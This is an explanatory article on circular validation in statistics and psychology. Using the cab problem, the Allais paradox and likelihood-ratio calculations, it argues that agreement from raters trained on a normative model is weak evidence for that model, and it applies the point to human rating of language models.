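# Circular validation when human raters have been trained on the model being tested

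## Normative models and the people used to test them

A normative model is a rule or theory that defines which judgement or choice is correct. For example, Bayes's rule sets how far new evidence should move a belief, and expected utility theory ranks options by the value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Researchers often test a normative model by asking people for their own judgements and counting how many agree with it. This test is less reliable when those people learned the model beforehand, chose their field because they already liked the model, or saw its answers before giving their own, because their agreement may only repeat what they learned. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem, since they rely on human judgement both to train their systems and to check them.

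### The cab problem

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) examines a problem that has since become a standard exercise. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tested the witness in similar conditions, the witness named each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

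Bayes's rule takes the share of accidents in which a Blue cab would draw the report "Blue" and divides it by the share in which any cab would:

P(Blue, given the report "Blue") = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would mistake 17 of those for Blue. Of the 29 reports of "Blue", 12 would be right.

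Many people answer differently. In a passage that the statistician Gelman discusses in *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, Kahneman wrote that readers often ignore the base rates, which are the proportions of Green and Blue cabs. Someone who ignores them altogether answers 80%. In a second version of the problem, the companies run equal numbers of cabs, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the average answer is close to 41%.

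Suppose a researcher wants to confirm Bayes's rule and gives the first version to 100 statistics graduates, of whom 90 answer 41%. The result shows that the graduates recognised a case for the rule, remembered it and did the sum, but it is much weaker evidence about the rule itself. Bar-Hillel (1983) observed in *The base rate fallacy controversy* that training in experimental methodology instils the importance of considering base rates. So the graduates' teachers deliberately taught the habit that leads people to answer 41% rather than 80%. The graduates answer 41% because they were taught to, whether or not they would have reached that answer alone.

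The philosopher Dewey, in *Arbitrating Norms for Reasoning Tasks*, makes the same point about school algebra. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though most people say 10. Dewey argues that if subjects solved such puzzles at a high rate, the best explanation would be that they had learned algebra at school and were following its rules, which would make the result "little more than an artefact of our experimental inputs".

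The graduates' agreement with Bayes's rule is some evidence for the rule, since statistics departments teach it because mathematicians can prove it, and would presumably have dropped it long ago if it were faulty. But the researcher already had that evidence, because the proof is in the textbook. The agreement of 90 people who learned the rule there does not count as 90 independent confirmations.

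Bayes's rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so no survey could overturn it, but that proof doesn't show that 0.15 is the right number to put into it. Gelman points out that neither version of the cab problem is fully specified, because both rest on unstated assumptions of independence or random sampling. A reader commenting on the post imagined that the Green company hires strictly and tracks its drivers, so that Green cabs are involved in only 10% of accidents despite being 85% of the fleet. The starting probability for Blue would then be 0.90, and the same witness's testimony would raise it to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. The commenter complained that students learn from repeated exercises of this kind to assume that two groups are alike whenever the problem doesn't say whether they are. If that is right, the graduates learned this assumption along with Bayes's rule,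 and a survey in which 90 of them answer 41% doesn't support the assumption.

### Three claims that human data may support

How useful the graduates' answers are as evidence depends on whether the researcher wants to show that people do reason in line with the model, that they ought to, or that an AI system meets the model's standard.

The right sample for testing a claim about how people reason depends on which people the claim covers. An agency that wants to know whether its own statisticians allow for base rates should test statisticians, because their training is part of what it wants to measure. The same sample is useless for learning how people handle probability without instruction. Untrained readers who do better with the second version of the cab problem are more helpful, since they had no lesson between the two versions and the change of wording alone changed their answers. Kahneman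 attributed the improvement to the accident figures, which suggest a causal story about reckless Green drivers. Gelman's remark allows another explanation, that each wording leads readers to make different background assumptions. Under either explanation, the finding is about reasoning, and a statistics course cannot have produced it.

The claim that people *ought* to reason by a model is harder to support with data of any kind. In *Foundations of Rationality*, Chater (2025) describes rationality in the narrow sense as adherence to normative standards that constitute justifiable reasoning. People have long disputed which standards deserve that status. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) recounts how Bayesian updating and expected utility maximisation became the foundation of economics during the Cold War, and how psychologists in the 1970s adopted them as a universal norm for individual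 decisions.

Dewey distinguishes a "task norm", which defines what counts as a solution to a problem regardless of who or what is solving it, from a "cognitive norm", which defines what counts as a rational use of limited human mental capacities. Dewey's main example is the Wason selection task, in which subjects see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Subjects must pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the sentence "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other" is true. Classical logic requires turning over the A and the 7, because either could reveal an A paired with a number other than 2. Certain three-valued logics require only the A. A Bayesian alternative recommends the card with the highest expected yield of information, but the task doesn't supply the probabilities needed to calculate this,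 and different probabilities can favour any of the four cards.

Dewey argues that experimenters cannot choose between such task norms by checking which answer people prefer, or even which answer intelligent people prefer. The norm has to be specified in the instructions. Raters, the people whose judgements serve as data or as the standard in a test, therefore add nothing to a task norm. Their judgement could matter only to the further question of whether people should follow the norm outside the puzzle, and it helps there only if they reached it through their own reasoning.

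To make the card task determinate, Dewey proposes that an experimenter could show subjects examples of the inferences that classical logic allows. Dewey concedes that the examples can prime subjects to answer in the same way, and suggests mixing in other inferences as distractors. But the more clearly an experimenter explains which standard applies, the weaker the answers are as evidence of whether people would have adopted it unprompted.

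The remaining claim concerns AI, and most of the systems in question are language models. A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which word or fragment of a word comes next. By predicting one fragment after another it produces whole answers to questions. (The word "model" here has nothing to do with normative models: a language model is a machine, and a normative model is a standard by which one might judge it.)

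After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further using human ratings. Raters compare or score its answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kinds of answers more likely, often with the help of a second model trained to predict the raters' scores. To test the finished model, developers again ask raters to score its answers, or they compare them with experts' answers to the same questions.

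The statistics graduates are ideal raters for some of these tests. If a developer claims only that a system applies Bayes's rule correctly to textbook problems, the raters need to know the rule, but it does not matter how they came to believe it, because they are only checking answers against it. A developer who claims that the system reasons well about real accidents needs more from the raters than knowledge of the rule. Suppose the system declines to give a figure for the cab problem because the accident rates of the two companies are missing. A graduate who is looking for 41% will mark the answer wrong, even though Gelman has made the same objection.

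### Circular validation

Validation means gathering evidence that a model, a standard or an AI system is right for its purpose. It is circular when the human data would have looked much the same if the model were wrong, because the model helped to produce the data. If statistics departments had taught their students to ignore base rates, the graduates would have answered 80% with the same near-unanimity. Agreement that is equally likely whether the model is right or wrong has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change belief in the model.

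Both halves of the definition matter. A question so easy that everyone gets it right is a weak test, but it is circular only if the model influenced the answers. A model can also influence its raters without making the test circular. If a bookmaker teaches Bayes's rule to trainees and then counts their winnings, the rule has influenced every bet they place, but a bad rule would still lose them money. The words "much the same" also make circularity a matter of degree. A good course teaches students to find faults as well as to follow rules, and some graduates would object to a rule that gave absurd results. The value of their agreement depends on how many would object, which is an empirical question.

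In *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation*, Hahn (2011) reviews the charges of circularity that psychologists have often made against one another, and asks whether circularity was really the underlying fault. One of the articles reviewed is *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, in which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same dataset both to select measurements and to analyse the ones selected. For example, a researcher might scan thousands of points in the brain, keep those that best match a personality score, and then report how well those points match it. The match will look strong even if the data are noise. Testing probability theory on people who passed examinations in probability comes close to the same mistake, because the examinations removed many of those who would have disagreed with the theory.

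Hahn's question is useful because a circle need not be harmful. In *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005) had already used a Bayesian analysis to clarify when circular reasoning is good and when it is bad. On a Bayesian view, the worth of a circular argument depends on how much support reaches the conclusion from outside the circle.

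To read temperature from the height of a column of mercury, one must know how mercury expands as it warms, but it seems impossible to find that out without measuring temperature first. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, describes how recent philosophers of measurement have answered this problem. Scientists improve their instruments, the better instruments allow sharper tests of theory, and the better theory leads to more stable instruments. Over many rounds of this process, the circularity does no harm. It becomes a threat when scientists have no independent way of checking whether a procedure measures what they intend. Luchetti adds that psychology has a special difficulty because human beings are both the object of measurement and the measuring instrument.

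Thermometer readings and the theory of temperature can each be used to correct the other, but in a statistics course the correction is mostly of students by the textbook. A student who answers 80% when the rule gives a different figure loses marks, and nobody revises the textbook. Repeated teaching and testing therefore does not build up evidence for the rule, however many years it continues.

*Impairment Arguments, Interests, and Circularity*, a paper on a different subject, describes two defenses that philosophers tend to offer for circular arguments. The first is that there are independent reasons to accept the conclusion. Bayes's rule has independent support from its proof, but the survey of graduates adds nothing to that support. The second is that no other way of arguing is available, as when people must use their own faculties to show that their faculties are reliable. A researcher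 using a cab problem cannot offer this defense, because people who never studied statistics are easy to find.

### How a model reaches its raters

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for the two-way influence between scientific classifications and the people classified. *The looping effects of psychological theories* (2025) extends the idea beyond classification. A normative model can influence the raters used to test it in several ways, and more than one may affect the same rater.

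- Selection: people who already find a model convincing are more likely to study it, to win places and jobs that depend on it, and to stay in the field.
- Teaching: courses and textbooks supply the model's answers, together with the assumptions needed to reach them.
- Use in practice: professionals who apply a theory every day may come to judge and choose as it prescribes.
- Rating instructions: the organisers of a test may build the model into the rubric, the written list of criteria by which raters score an answer.
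- Sight of the AI's answers: a rater who reads a system's answer before forming a view may simply adopt it.

A selection effect is a difference that existed before training, while an instruction effect is a change in judgement caused by learning the model. Either could produce a group of people who answer 41%, so a researcher cannot distinguish the two effects by surveying the group once. To do so, the researcher needs the same people's answers from before they enrolled, or a comparison in which people were randomly assigned to take the course or not.

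## How much agreement from trained people should count

When a statistics graduate answers 41% to the cab problem, a researcher cannot tell from the answer alone whether the graduate worked it out or repeated it from a textbook. But the researcher can estimate how often graduates do each, and use that to calculate how much the answer should count as evidence.

### One trained rater

Let t be the probability that a trained rater repeats the taught answer whether or not it is true. Otherwise, the rater judges independently and agrees with the model with probability a if the model is right and b if it is wrong. If people have any ability to judge the matter, a is larger than b, but b is rarely zero because a wrong answer can still look plausible.

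A trained rater can therefore agree in two ways, by repeating or by judging:

P(agrees, if the model is right) = t + (1 − t)a

P(agrees, if the model is wrong) = t + (1 − t)b

Likelihood ratio = [t + (1 − t)a] / [t + (1 − t)b]

Repetition adds the same amount, t, to the top and the bottom of the fraction, which pulls the ratio towards one. With illustrative values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the results are:

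| t | Agreement if the model is right | Agreement if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.05 |

A researcher who starts out 50% confident that the model is right would be 73% confident after one untrained rater agreed with it. Agreement from a rater with a t of 0.5 would justify only 58% confidence, and from a rater with a t of 0.9, only 51%.

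The philosopher Barnett (2019) reaches a similar result in *Belief Dependence* by asking how well we can predict one opinion from another. If Chad copies all of Beth's answers on a logic exam, anyone who has seen Beth's paper already knows what Chad wrote, so Chad's paper adds nothing. In the cab problem, the textbook takes Beth's place. At t = 0.9, a researcher who has read the textbook can be at least 93% sure of the graduate's answer before hearing it, even if the model is wrong.

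### When a trained rater disagrees

A rater who repeats the taught answer cannot disagree with it, so every disagreement must come from independent judgement. The likelihood ratio for a disagreement is

(1 − t)(1 − a) / [(1 − t)(1 − b)] = (1 − a) / (1 − b) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

When a trained person disagrees, the term containing t cancels, so the disagreement divides the odds on the model by 3.5, just as an untrained person's would. At t = 0.9, if each rater independently either repeats or judges, it takes about 24 agreements to make up for one disagreement.

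The number of dissenters can therefore matter more than the size of the majority. Suppose 90 of 100 graduates agree with the model. If t is 0.5, a right model should produce about 90 agreements and a wrong one 65, so the result strongly supports the model. If t is 0.9, more of the agreement comes from teaching, and the expected numbers are 98 and 93. The same result is then evidence against the model, with a combined ratio of about 2,500 to 1, because ten dissenters are more than either hypothesis predicts but much closer to what a wrong model would produce. A sensible researcher would also start to suspect that t was lower than 0.9.

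Careless mistakes weaken this argument. Suppose that t is 0.9 and that raters who mean to repeat the taught answer get it wrong one time in twenty. The probability of disagreement is then 0.065 if the model is right and 0.115 if it is wrong, so the ratio of the two rises from 0.29 to 0.57. A researcher should ask dissenting raters for their reasons before giving their answers full weight, to find out whether they rejected the taught answer or just forgot it.

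Agreement also keeps its full value when the rater learned a rival model. If the rival course taught a different answer and the rater still gives the first model's answer, the rater must have reached it by independent judgement. The ratio is a/b, or 2.67, however thorough the rival course was. Barnett describes a related case, in which two reliable people look for chances to disagree with each other. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two people who judged independently.

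### Ten raters from one course

If ten untrained raters independently agree with the model, their combined likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.3)¹⁰, or about 18,000. If ten trained raters agree, each with a separate 50% chance of repeating the answer, the ratio is 1.38¹⁰, or about 26. Multiplying the trained raters' ratios is valid only if each rater repeats the answer independently of the others, which is unlikely if they took the same course from the same lecturer. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, recommends assessing related testimony jointly, by asking how probable all of it together would be under each hypothesis, which helps avoid double counting.

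Take the extreme case. With probability 0.5 the course makes all ten raters repeat the answer, and otherwise it influences none of them. The ratio for ten agreements is then

[t + (1 − t)a¹⁰] / [t + (1 − t)b¹⁰] = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.000006) ≈ 1.11

This is less than the 1.38 that a single such rater provides.

| Unanimous raters | Independent, untrained | t = 0.5, each repeats separately | t = 0.5, all repeat or none do |
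|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 1.92 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 19 | 2.65 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 135 | 5.1 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 18,000 | 26 | 1.11 |

Goldman's argument in *Experts* (2001) helps to explain the last column. Goldman asked when a layperson should give more weight to two agreeing experts than to one. The second expert's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Blind followers of a guru fail this test. So does anyone who echoes only 40% of the guru's opinions, if that rate is the same for true and false opinions.

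In the shared course, the second rater passes Goldman's test, because once one rater has agreed, another will agree with probability 0.91 if the model is right and 0.84 if it is wrong. The third rater fails it, with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.94. If the model is wrong, two independent raters would seldom both endorse it, so their agreement makes it 92% likely that the course took hold, in which case the third rater will also repeat the answer. If the model is right, the first two may well have judged for themselves, and a third independent rater has a one in five chance of dissenting. From the third rater onwards, each further agreement is therefore slightly more probable if the model is wrong. Unanimous agreement as a whole is always more probable if the model is right, but the ratio of the two probabilities falls towards one as raters are added, so unanimity becomes almost worthless as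 evidence.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same kind of problem in police line-ups. Earlier experiments had found that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time, and they estimated that a witness picks out an innocent one 13% of the time. They then allowed for a small chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether guilty or not. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased in this way, confidence in guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence than three. They connect this result with an ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, the high court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had condemned.

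The ten raters show why such a rule might make sense. If the course sways either all of them or none, a vote with nine agreeing and one dissenting means that all ten judged independently. Their combined ratio is then (0.8/0.3)⁹ × (0.2/0.7), or about 1,900, compared with 1.11 for a unanimous ten. But a real course might lead nine students to repeat the answer and leave one inattentive student to guess, and that 9–1 vote would be very weak evidence.

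Measured cases of dependence are less extreme. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts k raters with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

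k / [1 + (k − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on 91% of the unanimous items and only 63% of the others. Human panels did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli estimated those figures by drawing ten labels at random from the pooled human answers, a method that treats the annotators as interchangeable and could hide groups who think alike.

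Raters' agreement can count as a single judgment if they use the same method, even if they have never met or taken the same course. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same feature of the birds' walk, a method that is right 90% of the time. Even if they all discovered the method separately and always apply it correctly, their unanimous verdict on a chicken deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's verdict. Graduates of different universities who all apply Bayes's rule to the same starting figures are in a similar position.

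### If the teachers had good reasons

So far t has been the same whether the model is right or wrong. A defender of trained opinion can object that teachers don't choose what to teach at random. If they adopted the model because it passed independent tests, they probably wouldn't have taught a wrong model, and fewer raters would now be repeating it.

To allow for this, let t₁ be the chance of repetition if the model is right and t₀ the chance if it is wrong. For one rater the formula becomes

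[t₁ + (1 − t₁)a] / [t₀ + (1 − t₀)b]

With t₁ = 0.7 and t₀ = 0.3, one agreement has a ratio of 0.94/0.51, or 1.84, up from 1.38. For ten unanimous raters from one course, the ratio rises from 1.11 to 2.44. Disagreement also counts more heavily against the model. Its ratio falls from 0.29 to 0.12 because dissent is now rarer if the model is right.

The objection is correct, but it restores less than it may seem to. As more raters agree, the ratio approaches a limit of t₁/t₀, which is 2.33 here. Gunn and colleagues found the same kind of limit in a hypothetical example about a Roman pot that might come from Britain or Italy. A chemical test can distinguish the two, but some factories used an additive that makes nearly all their pots test as British. If 80% of those factories' pots are British, a long enough run of "British" results leaves the researcher only 80% confident that the pot is British.

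The 2.33 measures the value of learning that teachers chose this model, not the value of the raters' own judgement. A researcher who knows what the course contains already knows that the teachers chose it. Barnett makes this point in answer to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who had argued that a copied opinion can still add support if the copier first checked that the source was reliable. Suppose Chad looks into Beth's record, finds it good, and then copies her answer. Chad's favourable assessment is a reason to trust Beth, but the copying adds nothing to it. The assessment would be just as valuable if Chad fell ill and missed the exam. By the same reasoning, the researcher should count only once the tests that persuaded the teachers, as with the proof of Bayes's rule.

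Some students examine the teachers' choice before accepting it. Goldman allows that an expert who learned a view from another can still add support for it, by considering objections the first expert overlooked and finding that those objections fail. A student who does this could have rejected the model, so they count as an independent judge, in the 1 − t part of the formula.

### Estimating how much agreement is taught

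None of these calculations is much use to a researcher who does not know t. One way to estimate it is to give two groups of raters, trained and untrained, two kinds of question: taught cases, whose answers the course supplied, and new cases, to which the model applies but whose answers nobody in the study has learned. Researchers in Warsaw have used taught and untaught cases in this way with philosophy students. In an invented example, the percentages agreeing with the model are:

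| | Taught cases | New cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
| Untrained raters | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The untrained raters never learned any of the answers, so their 2-point difference suggests that the model's answers to the taught cases are slightly easier to accept. Without the teaching, the trained raters would presumably have shown the same difference and agreed on 62 + 2 = 64% of the taught cases. They agreed on 90%, and the extra 26 points are the effect of having learned those particular answers. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences: (90 − 62) − (60 − 58) = 26.

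The rate t is these 26 points divided by the 36% of the trained raters' answers that teaching could change, since the other 64% would have agreed anyway. This gives t = 0.26/0.36, or about 0.72. Solving 0.90 = t + (1 − t) × 0.64 gives the same result. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, call t the forward persuasion rate. They also define a backward rate, the share of the observed agreement that would not have occurred without the teaching, which here is 0.26/0.90, or 29%. Both rates assume that teaching never drives anyone away from the taught answer. If it sometimes does, the true rates may be higher than the calculated ones.

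Jun and Lee applied the method to a political education reform that Chinese provinces introduced in different years, using an existing survey of Peking University students. Among the first students to use the new textbooks in provinces that switched in 2007, the reform raised the share expressing relatively high trust in the central government by about 15 percentage points. An estimated 36% would not have expressed that level of trust under the old curriculum, so the forward rate was about 0.43. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.75, which shows that a study needs many raters to estimate t with any precision.

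In the invented example, if a and b are still 0.8 and 0.3, a t of 0.72 gives one trained rater's agreement on a taught case a likelihood ratio of only about 1.17. The crossed design does not provide a and b. Estimating them requires questions whose right answers are known in some other way, for example from an outcome criterion. With those estimates, the researcher should ignore the 90% and ask whether 64%, the estimated rate of independent agreement, is closer to the rate expected from a right model or a wrong one.

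### What could go wrong with the estimate

Comparing 90% with 62% directly would require the two sets of cases to be equally difficult. With an untrained group for comparison, the taught cases may be easier, as long as they are easier by the same amount for both groups. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes the corresponding assumption in economics, where researchers usually compare two periods of time rather than two kinds of question. The assumption is that the two groups' averages would have changed in parallel without the treatment. The treated group may start from a different level, so some selection is harmless. If people who enrol in statistics courses are more inclined to agree with Bayes's rule on every question, the subtraction removes that inclination, but it does not remove a liking for the particular answers the course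 taught.

A researcher can check for problems by adding a second set of new cases and testing whether the difference in differences between the two sets of new cases is close to zero. Economists run a similar check on the years before a policy begins, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have too little statistical power to detect a real problem.

Leakage can also make the taught share look too small. Some "untrained" raters may have read about the cab problem in a popular book, which would raise the 60%. If the new cases resemble classroom exercises, trained raters may recognise them, which would raise the 62%.

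The choice of scale can matter too. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) showed that two groups can change in parallel when measured in percentage points but not on another scale, such as log odds. The choice hardly matters in the invented example, because the untrained raters' two figures are so close, but for the Chinese textbooks, switching to log odds raised Jun and Lee's estimate of 0.43 by 13 points. Roth and Sant'Anna also found that scale doesn't matter if treatment is effectively random, which is a good reason to assign raters to the course randomly where possible.

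If random assignment is impossible, testing the same people before and after the course helps separate selection from instruction. Suppose the trained raters had already agreed on 75% of the taught cases and 61% of the new ones before their first lecture, and the untrained raters had agreed on 60% and 58% both times. The difference in differences before the course would have been (75 − 61) − (60 − 58) = 12 points. Selection would then account for 12 of the final 26 points, and instruction for only 14.

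The crossed design also has a more basic limitation, because it detects memorised answers but not a learned method. A graduate who has mastered Bayes's rule can apply it to any cab problem, whatever the numbers. If the trained raters agreed on 90% of the taught cases and 88% of the new ones, the difference in differences would be zero, although the course might be responsible for nearly all of the gap between their 88% and the untrained raters' 58%. Only answers from before the course, or random assignment, would reveal this.

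Even independent agreement is worth more on some new cases than on others. When every serious model gives the same answer, people will tend to give it too, whichever model is right, so b is nearly as high as a. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.75, an untrained rater's agreement has a ratio of only 1.07. Cases where rival models disagree are much more useful. If a rater who trained in classical logic and understands the card task turns over only the A, which is the correct choice under some three-valued logics, the training cannot explain the choice.

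## Whether understanding a rule makes people accept it

Training can also make a person's agreement better evidence that the model is right. Someone who doesn't understand a rule may reject it by mistake or accept it for a bad reason, and a good explanation should reduce both errors. It raises a, the chance that an independent judge agrees with a right model, and lowers b, the chance that the judge agrees with a wrong one. Suppose a course raises a from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers b from 0.3 to 0.1. Agreement from a student who still judges independently then has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 2.67 for an untrained person. But the course also makes some students repeat what they heard. If t, the share who do this, is 0.5, the ratio for a trained student drops to 0.95/0.55, or 1.73. With these numbers, a trained student's agreement is stronger evidence than an untrained person's only if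 t is below about 0.28.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested normative models using their "understanding/acceptance principle", which holds that the better people understand a problem, the more readily they accept the rule that is right for it. If more people adopt a rule after thinking harder about it, that is evidence for the rule. If they understand it better but are no more willing to accept it, the rule may be wrong, or at least wrong for that problem.

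Stanovich and West credited the idea to a 1974 article by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. Hardman (2000), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, calls this a misreading. He says some of the views come from an imaginary dialogue in the article. By his account, Slovic and Tversky simply set out to test whether reasonable people accept a certain axiom once they see it clearly stated, and their subjects often didn't accept it.

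### The Allais problem

The axiom belongs to expected utility theory. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais used a lunch break to put two choices to Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose axioms became the standard statement of the theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, give the dollar amounts that Savage later published:

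| Choice | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| First | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| Second | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. No assignment of utilities can justify that pair. Write u(x) for the utility of winning x thousand dollars. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

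u(500) > 0.10 u(2,500) + 0.89 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(500) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(500) > 0.10 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.11 u(500) + 0.89 u(0) < 0.10 u(2,500) + 0.90 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(500) < 0.10 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0), the reverse of the earlier inequality.

The choices conflict with the independence axiom, which requires anyone who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery. Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, is that an event should not affect a choice if it would bring the same result whichever option one takes. He illustrated the conflict with an imagined draw from 100 numbered tickets.

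| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4. If those tickets are ignored, Gambles 1 and 3 are identical, and so are Gambles 2 and 4. After seeing this, Savage switched his preference from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that the change had corrected an error.

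Allais saw no error to correct. A prudent person may care a great deal about a 1% risk of getting nothing when the alternative is a certain fortune, and much less about the same 1% when either gamble will probably pay nothing. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais intended this as an argument about how a rational person may choose. Economists later treated the example mainly as evidence about how people do choose.

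Savage's change of mind fits the understanding/acceptance principle, but it is poor evidence for the axiom because he had a theory to defend. His first answer is more informative, since he broke one of his own axioms before stopping to think about it. He also admitted that he still felt intuitively attracted to his original choices.

### Experiments that explained the axiom

Slovic and Tversky gave 29 subjects a version of the problem. Those who had obeyed the axiom then read an Allais-style argument against it, and those who had broken it read a Savage-style argument for it. All of them then chose again, and 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would. With so few subjects, the true share could be roughly 40% to 75%, and no money was at stake. Still, if the axiom were as compelling as its defenders thought, far fewer people should have rejected it after reading an argument for or against it.

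In another experiment, 39 new subjects read and rated both arguments before choosing. According to Mongin, they tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices clearly fitted expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results, which leave it unclear whether choices or ratings better measure what someone accepts.

The economist Kenneth MacCrimmon had earlier run a similar study with 38 business people, who received two written answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending the axiom and the other defending Allais's choices. MacCrimmon then interviewed the subjects to check that they had understood, and during the interviews they moved towards the axiom. But an interviewer who keeps explaining a point to someone who has rejected it may seem to be hinting at the right answer. To avoid this, Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second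 round of choices. Herbert Moskowitz let his subjects discuss the arguments among themselves. They also moved towards expected utility theory, though a significant proportion kept to Allais's choices.

Much later, researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 subjects. The subjects knew that the computer would pick one of their choices at random and pay them according to the outcome of that choice.

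| First pair of choices | Argument shown | Number of subjects | Moved to the side the argument favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the axiom | For the axiom | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| Obeyed the axiom | For Allais's choices | 87 | 31 (36%) |

Two others stopped obeying the axiom without adopting Allais's choices. In total, 87 subjects obeyed the axiom before the arguments and 86 did afterwards. If the researchers had shown the case for the axiom only to the subjects who broke it, they could have reported that explanation raised compliance from 59% to 81%.

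The figures also show how easily a single argument can persuade. At most one side can be right about whether the axiom binds every rational person, yet at least 36% of each argument's readers switched to its side. Some of them would probably have switched anyway, since people often change their minds when they repeat a choice between lotteries. A group that chose twice without reading an argument would have shown how many.

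The experiment offers some support for the idea that reflection removes mistakes. Some subjects had broken the axiom the opposite way from Allais by choosing Gambles 2 and 3, a pair the researchers knew of no argument for. After the arguments, subjects moved away from this pair and kept or adopted Allais's, which has a defence. Violations had been split fairly evenly between the two patterns, but afterwards 50 subjects chose Allais's pair and only 11 chose the reverse.

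The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a conclusion closer to Savage's by starting with rules rather than choices. They asked subjects which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% selected the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of these people then broke it. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. A rule may look more attractive in general terms than next to a choice it forbids. Subjects selected control rules with no such appeal less often, so they weren't simply approving whatever the experimenters offered. But preferring the principle to a silly rule does not show that they would prefer it to Allais's.

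### Whether abler people accept the standard rules

A researcher can look at who already follows a rule instead of explaining it. Stanovich and West reasoned that more able and more reflective people are more likely to understand a problem, so they should give the right answer more often. They relied on positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. If experimenters mark a reasoning task by the wrong rule, the scores should break this pattern.

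They compared students' scores on reasoning tasks, marked against the usual normative models, with their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. The first study had about 180 students and the second about 530.

| Task | Correlation with SAT, first study | Correlation with SAT, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Wason card task | 0.39 | not included |
| Statistical reasoning | 0.35 | 0.38 |
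| Evaluating arguments | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Seven tasks combined | not included | 0.55 |

In the syllogism task, the logical answer can conflict with the believable one. For example, "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk" is valid, but its conclusion is false. Syllogism scores had a correlation of 0.47 with SAT scores, so SAT scores account for about 22% of the variation in syllogism scores. Measures of bias correlated more weakly with SAT scores, from −0.17 to −0.22, and students with higher SAT scores tended to show less bias.

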